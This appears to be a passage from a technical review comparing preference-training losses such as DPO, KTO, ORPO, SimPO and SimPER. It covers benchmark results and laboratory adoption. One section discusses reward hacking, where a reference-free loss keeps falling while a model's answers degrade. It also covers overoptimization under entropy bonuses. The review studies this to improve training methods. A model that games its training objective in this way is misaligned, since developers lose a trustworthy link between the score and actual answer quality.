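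Both groups used the same base model and datasets, but much else differed. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the public SFT model behind Zephyr-β and tested with eight solved examples in the prompt. They trained every method with the RMSProp optimizer, batches of 32 and DPO's default learning rate. Meng and colleagues trained their own SFT model and tested with five examples. They used the Adam optimizer, batches of 128 and a learning rate chosen separately for each method.

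The starting models were 11 points apart, so the changes are more informative than the final scores. KTO gained 14.5 points in one paper and 10.4 in the other. DPO gained 1.0 in the KTO paper and lost 6.4 in the SimPO paper. ORPO's results conflict most, since it lost 2.5 points in the KTO paper and gained 14.0 in the SimPO paper.

One possible cause is ORPO's weight λ, which was 0.1 in the KTO paper's run, whereas Meng and colleagues chose among four values from 0.1 to 2. Another is batch size, since smaller batches give the model about four times as many updates per pass through the data. The learning rate is a less likely cause because both papers kept it at or below 10⁻⁶. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, so the cause is still unknown.

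In each paper's tests, Mistral 7B scored higher on GSM8K after KTO than after DPO. KTO had no such advantage with Llama-3-Base, whose score fell by more than seven points after either method.

### Drift and reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means that a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. For a loss such as SimPO's, which uses no separate reward model, it means that the loss keeps falling while the answers get worse.

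This is possible because SimPO's loss depends only on the difference between two average log probabilities. In the earlier example, the chosen answer averaged −1.0 per token and the rejected one −1.2, for a loss of 1.037. If training lowers the averages to −3.0 and −4.0, the loss drops to 0.313, even though the probability of a typical token in the chosen answer has fallen from 37% to 5%. The lost probability has gone to other continuations, and the loss does not measure whether they are good or bad.

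Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates, though they saw no such collapse in well-tuned runs. A reference model does not rule this out, because DPO's loss also depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. But DPO at least measures each answer against a fixed starting point.

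*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* measured the KL divergence between Mistral-Base models trained with SimPO or DPO and their starting model, and found it reasonably small for SimPO. Raising β reduced the divergence for both methods, more sharply for DPO. A smaller β gave better AlpacaEval 2 scores despite more drift, so the paper suggests that staying close to a weak starting model may not be worthwhile.

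The low KL divergence is only moderately reassuring. Meng and colleagues measured it on chosen answers from held-out pairs, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's own answers. Their measurement could miss a shift towards kinds of answers absent from the data. The main Mistral-Base run also used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, less than a third of the rate at which Llama 3 lost its mathematical ability.

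Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried KTO without a reference model, which is a more direct test. This version scored 47.5 on GSM8K, against 53.5 for standard KTO, and 57.5 on MMLU, against 58.6. Its GSM8K score was still 7.5 points higher than DPO's.

### SimPO and entropy

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, gave SimPO a theoretical derivation similar to DPO's. They replaced RLHF's KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over different answers. The policy then maximizes

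$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi)$$

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, H is the entropy and α sets the size of the bonus. Solving for the reward of the best policy gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared, as in DPO. This leaves the difference between two log probabilities, with no reference model.

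This derivation leads to the preference term of CPO. It does not produce SimPO's length normalization or target margin, both of which Çağatan and Akgün describe as practical additions.

Their experiments are more informative about drift. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO on this task, SimPO overoptimized at every margin they tried, from 0 to 2. The log probabilities of the training answers collapsed, and larger margins made the problem worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ SimPO worked well. As in the Llama 3 results, limiting drift without a reference model depends largely on a low learning rate.

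Çağatan and Akgün then tested the entropy bonus in online training, where the policy writes new answers and a reward model scores them. They ran more than 40 configurations on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training was stable with a KL penalty, but all three sizes overoptimized with the entropy bonus. At 10⁻⁷ the smallest and largest models trained stably with the bonus, but the 2.8B model failed to improve on SFT even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. The 1B model did about as well without the bonus, so its stability did not depend on it.

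They attribute the difference to how the two terms respond as the policy drifts. A KL penalty grows with distance from the reference model and pulls the policy back. An entropy bonus grows when the policy's answers become less probable, so it can reward further drift. When they penalised entropy instead of rewarding it, the 1B model became stable at 10⁻⁶, but the 2.8B model still did not improve reliably.

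These online runs did not use SimPO itself, which learns from a fixed set of answers. Each configuration ran only once, on a single task, so the odd result for the middle-sized model could be chance. The difference between the KL penalty and the entropy bonus is more dependable, because it was large and recurred across model sizes. It is a reason to be cautious about extending SimPO to online training, but it is weaker evidence about SimPO's ordinary use.

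### Comparisons with equal tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues ran the most thorough independent comparison of ORPO, SimPO and DPO. They tested eight methods with the same SFT models and data, and in the main experiments tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They also changed ORPO, moving its SFT term into a separate first stage and adding a β to scale its log odds.

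Moving SFT into a separate stage made a large difference. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, one-stage ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. SFT followed by training on the odds-ratio term alone reached 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Starting from the SFT model but keeping the SFT term in the loss gave only 13.4%. Tuning β in the main experiments added 3.5 points.

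ORPO therefore lost much of its chat performance by training in a single stage, which is its main practical attraction. The result also matches the SimPO experiment, in which an SFT term lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score. But the term also preserved mathematical performance in that experiment, and Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test whether their two-stage version of ORPO loses this benefit.

Their main finding concerns how a loss uses the two answers in a pair. Pairwise losses, including DPO, ORPO and SimPO, depend on the difference between the answers' scores. Pointwise losses separately raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's. The results on Arena-Hard for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

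| Method | Type of loss | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5% |
| ORPO, two-stage | pairwise | 20.9% |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 1.5 to 2 points, so the order within the pairwise group means little. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, and the same happened on AlpacaEval 2 and with Mistral 7B. If the pairwise and pointwise labels were irrelevant, all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four would be equally likely. The observed split is the most extreme of these, which gives a p-value of 0.014. This test treats the methods as independent, although several of their losses are closely related.

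The difference disappeared on easier and harder tasks. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarised Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons, and APO-Zero came first. On UltraFeedback, no method was consistently best for the same model. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity by continuing to move the scores of pairs it already ranks correctly. That would matter less on easy tasks, where the model has capacity to spare, and on tasks too hard for it to use the extra capacity.

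Gorbatovski and colleagues tested KTO only as a special case called APO-Zero. If z₀ is zero and both weights are 1, KTO's losses for a chosen and a rejected answer add up to APO-Zero's loss plus a constant. The comparison therefore suggests that KTO may lose some quality when pairs are available. It may understate standard KTO's performance, since Ethayarajh and colleagues found that removing z₀ lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 49.5.

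Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, the alternatives perform about as well as DPO or worse. A reference model did seem to help when they used only 1% to 5% of the SFT data. DPO and IPO, which both use one, then did better than the other methods. But they chose the settings in runs with the full SFT data, and methods without a reference model might have needed different settings with less data.

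Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, tested whether SimPO's margin can replace the reference model. They point out that SimPO's loss is the same as length-normalized DPO with an imaginary reference model that favours every chosen answer by the same amount. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a blend of this imaginary model and the real one worked better than either alone. In the same setup, adding a margin to ordinary DPO lowered its score.

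The real reference model therefore seems to carry some useful information about individual pairs that a fixed margin lacks. But a blend also has one more setting to tune, which alone makes some improvement likely. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO can manage without that information because the reference model's contribution stayed within a narrow range in their DPO run, so a constant could approximate it.

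### Training on one subject and testing on another

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared DPO, KTO and ORPO, but not SimPO, with two online methods, PPO and GRPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on preferences from one domain, such as summaries of Reddit posts, and tested them on another, such as news articles.

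On that task, Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts but only 58.1% on news, a gap of 31.8 points. The gap was 38.0 points for KTO without SFT, 25.7 for ORPO and 3.8 for GRPO. GRPO's gap was small because it did much worse than DPO on Reddit posts, while its 58.8% on news was almost the same as DPO's. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless take the gaps as evidence that methods trained on fixed answers specialise too much.

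KTO had the best result on safety without extra training data. After training on cybercrime prompts without SFT, the KTO version of OLMo gave safe answers to 76.5% of prompts about violence, compared with 58.1% for DPO. But KTO's advantage depended on the set-up. On Llama, it scored 70.5% without SFT and 35.5% when SFT on the cybercrime data came first.

DPO's reference model did not reliably preserve safety either. After SFT on answers from a larger model, OLMo scored 95.6% on the violence prompts. DPO on the same data then lowered the score to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%.

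Training data from the new domain made more difference than the choice of loss. Karouzos and colleagues had the larger model write preferred summaries of news articles, then trained Llama on them. With this data, KTO won 83.0% of comparisons on news, ORPO 82.4% and DPO 78.5%. SFT on the same summaries, with no preference training, won 83.4%. However, the models trained on fixed answers from the larger model produced nearly identical summaries when sampled repeatedly, and often copied the larger model's stock phrases.

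## Use by laboratories and in training software

A laboratory may use a method in a model's final training recipe, borrow only part of it, or test it and choose something else. Support in a software library is weaker evidence of adoption, since it shows only that developers can use a method. Microsoft Research and LG AI Research have both published recipes that draw on these methods.

### KTO in Orca-Math

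Microsoft Research used KTO in February 2024, the month the method appeared. In *Orca-Math*, Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B to solve school mathematics problems. They began with SFT on 200,000 problems with solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model then attempted each problem four times, and GPT-4 marked the attempts right or wrong. The researchers trained one copy on the resulting pairs with DPO and another with KTO, kept the KTO version, and repeated the process with new attempts from it.

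| GSM8K score | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| First round, starting from SFT (79.91) | 84.23 | 85.06 |
| Second round, starting from the first KTO model | 84.91 | 86.87 |

One laboratory tried both KTO and DPO and rejected DPO, though the margin was small. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, KTO led by 11 questions in the first round and 26 in the second, and each score has a standard error of about one percentage point. Both methods used the same β and, within each round, the same learning rate, so neither had its own settings.

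Another experiment by Mitra and colleagues favours KTO far more strongly. On about 80,000 problems all four attempts were correct, so they used wrong solutions to other problems as the rejected answers. When they left those 80,000 problems out of the first round, KTO scored 85.22, almost the same as before, while DPO fell to 60.73.

They did not establish why. Each remaining pair contrasted a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, so DPO may have made both less probable, as Meng and colleagues suspected in their own mathematics results. KTO may have avoided this for correct solutions because its loss rises when they become less probable. Each method was run only once, but a drop of 23.5 points is hard to attribute to chance.

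Microsoft had pairs for every problem, so it did not need KTO's ability to work without them.

### From SimPO to SimPER at LG

The evidence that LG used SimPO itself is incomplete. *EXAONE 3.5* (2024), which describes models with 2.4, 7.8 and 32 billion parameters, lists DPO and SimPO as examples of the algorithms LG applied after SFT, but does not specify which models or stages used each one. LG AI Research mentions only SFT and DPO in its public announcement of the same models.

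The recipe also included safeguards unrelated to the choice of loss. LG sampled answers from several models and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. It then discarded pairs on which a second reward model disagreed too much, and trained in successive stages to limit over-optimization. The 32B model scored 60.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control, against 41.0% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. The gap is not evidence for SimPO, because the two models differ in their data and almost everything else.

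LG's next recipe is more definite. For the reasoning models in *EXAONE Deep* (2025), released in March 2025, it used SimPER, a loss that Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, had proposed a month earlier. SimPER takes SimPO's average log probability and turns it back into a probability, the same P(y) that appears in ORPO. Its loss is the rejected answer's P minus the chosen answer's, with no reference model and no β or margin to tune:

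$$L_{\text{SimPER}} = -P(y_w) + P(y_l)$$

In the earlier worked example, where the chosen answer averaged −1.0 per token and the rejected one −1.2, SimPER's loss is 0.301 − 0.368 = −0.067. If training lowers the averages to −3.0 and −4.0, SimPER's loss rises to −0.031, whereas SimPO's falls. SimPER therefore discourages this particular collapse. In runs on Mistral 7B, Xiao and colleagues found that the chosen answers lost less probability under SimPER than under SimPO at any setting they tried. They also report that SimPER beat existing methods by up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.

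EXAONE Deep's preference stage used 20,000 examples, compared with 1.6 million for SFT. LG calls this stage "DPO" throughout *EXAONE Deep* and names SimPER only once, as the algorithm used. A laboratory can thus write "DPO" in a summary when the loss has no reference model, which may also explain the two accounts of EXAONE 3.5.

LG used SimPER again in its general-purpose models of July 2025, but for a different purpose. *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning had improved the models' reasoning but made them worse at other kinds of task, so LG added two stages of preference training afterwards. The model wrote 4 to 16 answers to each query. On reasoning problems with checkable answers, the first stage used the shortest correct answer as the chosen one, to shorten the model's reasoning. The second stage used scores for human preference and for staying in one language. LG cites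 the SimPO paper, among others, for building pairs from the model's own answers, so it drew on that work for its data as well as its loss.

In January 2026 LG extended SimPER to groups of answers for K-EXAONE, a model with 236 billion parameters. The new loss, GrouPER, appears in *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026):

$$L_{\text{GrouPER}} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,P(y_i)$$

Here G is the number of answers to a prompt. The weight A_i is 1 for the answer with the highest reward and −1 for the one with the lowest, and the others fall in between in proportion to their rewards. With only two answers, the formula is half of SimPER's loss. LG states that GrouPER improves performance in general domains such as chat and creative writing.

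Three months later, LG brought the reference model back for part of its training. EXAONE 4.5 handles images as well as text, and according to *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026), LG trained it with DPO on vision tasks because the reference model makes optimization stable. On text it used GrouPER, which can learn from several rejected answers at once. LG presents the claim about stability as an engineering judgement, not an experimental result. Developers rarely explain, as LG does here, why they use a reference model for one kind of data and not for another.

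### Length normalization on its own

SimPER and GrouPER both keep SimPO's division by length but drop its logistic curve and target margin. Other developers may keep DPO with its reference model and add only the division by length. This is hard to trace because, according to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), length normalization is common in DPO-like training even when nobody states it. Developers who use it may not have taken it from SimPO, since Yuan and colleagues were already dividing by length in 2023. Meng and colleagues got mixed results with length-normalized DPO, so their work gives no general reason to expect an improvement.

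### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

From 2025, LG's training also included reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For EXAONE 4.0, a rule-based checker marked mathematics answers, and code had to pass a set of tests. On science questions, a language model rechecked answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. This kind of training needs neither preference pairs nor a reward model trained on them.

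LG's algorithms are variants of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek developed. The policy writes several answers to a problem, and training raises the probability of those that do better than the rest of the group. In AGAPO, LG's version for EXAONE 4.0 and K-EXAONE, each answer's initial score is its own reward minus the average reward of the others. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. LG then rescales these scores across the whole batch.

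For EXAONE 4.0, LG included a KL penalty against a reference model in its reinforcement learning to preserve what the model had learned in SFT. It removed the penalty for K-EXAONE to improve performance and save computation.

| Model | Date | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 | December 2024 | DPO and SimPO given as examples | none listed |
| EXAONE Deep | March 2025 | SimPER | GRPO variant |
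| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | SimPER | AGAPO, with KL penalty |
| K-EXAONE | January 2026 | GrouPER | AGAPO, without KL penalty |
| EXAONE 4.5 | April 2026 | DPO for vision, GrouPER for text | GRPO |

LG credits earlier studies, including the Tülu 3 project at the American non-profit institute Ai2, with showing that GRPO and verifiable rewards work well together. LG still used preference training alongside reinforcement learning. Programs can check a sum but not the tone of a conversation, and K-EXAONE's preference stage covered chat, safety and creative writing, as well as following instructions and using tools.

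One developer's reports do not establish what the whole field does, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about how they train their strongest models and seldom name the loss functions. This lack of disclosure is not evidence that they tried KTO, ORPO or SimPO and rejected them.

### Research uses

KTO has been useful to researchers whose data does not come in pairs. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted to make reasoning models more accurate on factual questions. They asked Qwen3-8B each question with its reasoning mode on and off. When only one of the two answers was correct, they labelled the reasoning desirable if the answer given with it was correct and undesirable if that answer was wrong. This gave 4,830 desirable and 2,143 undesirable examples. DPO could not have used them as they stood, because the desirable and undesirable examples came from different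 questions.

They also changed KTO's reward. They divided each chain of reasoning into segments, classified the segments into 15 types, such as self-verification or retrieval, and looked at which type followed which. In the new reward, a step counts for more if it is unusually common in examples with the same label.

Ordinary KTO gave mixed results. On NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 34.1% to 35.5% but lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's from 29.9% to 29.2%. KTO made the training possible, but much of the benefit came from Wang and colleagues' modifications, which brought the two models to 37.3% and 31.0%. On a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ordinary KTO raised accuracy from 2.9% to 8.5%, but SFT reached 10.9%.

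People often like or dislike single pictures, so image generation also produces the unpaired feedback that KTO can use. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. They applied the loss to individual steps because calculating the probability of a whole image is impractical.

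Human raters preferred the resulting images to those of a version trained with DPO. The images also won under automatic scorers, with win rates from 51.6% to 78.4% depending on the scorer. KTO's S-shaped curve worked better than the other curves the researchers tried. The researchers derived the likes and dislikes from an existing dataset of pairs rather than from ratings of single images, and counted an image as liked if anyone had ever preferred it to another.

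*Dr. SoW*, a November 2024 paper on replacing human annotation, uses SimPO to avoid the memory and computation that a reference model requires. The researchers found SimPO's training unstable and searched for new settings on every dataset, with β between 10 and 18, several times the values in the SimPO paper. *Explicit Preference Optimization* also warns that training SimPO to convergence is never feasible, because it overfits without a reference model.

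### Support in Hugging Face's TRL

TRL is an open-source library for training language models after pre-training. Hugging Face, which maintains it, separates stable methods from experimental ones. In *TRL v1.0*, the March 2026 announcement of version 1.0, the stable methods are SFT, DPO, reward modelling and the reinforcement learning methods GRPO and RLOO, along with close variants. The announcement gives ORPO as an example of an experimental method.

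One 2026 index of Hugging Face's *TRL* marks KTO, ORPO and CPO as experimental. In an index from later that year, Hugging Face removed the mark from KTO but kept it for ORPO and CPO.

SimPO has no trainer of its own in either index. In 2024, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* listed SimPO's margin as an option of the CPO trainer. That trainer's default β was 0.1, while Meng and colleagues used 2 to 2.5, so anyone who switched to SimPO without changing β was using a method quite different from the published one.

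These labels are only a rough guide to how much people use each method. Hugging Face decides whether to promote a method by weighing how much people use it against how much work it takes to maintain, so KTO's promotion could reflect more users, simpler code or both. Anyone can still use an experimental method. On the package page for version 1.11, Hugging Face introduces the library with SFT, GRPO and DPO, which suggests roughly where its priorities are.
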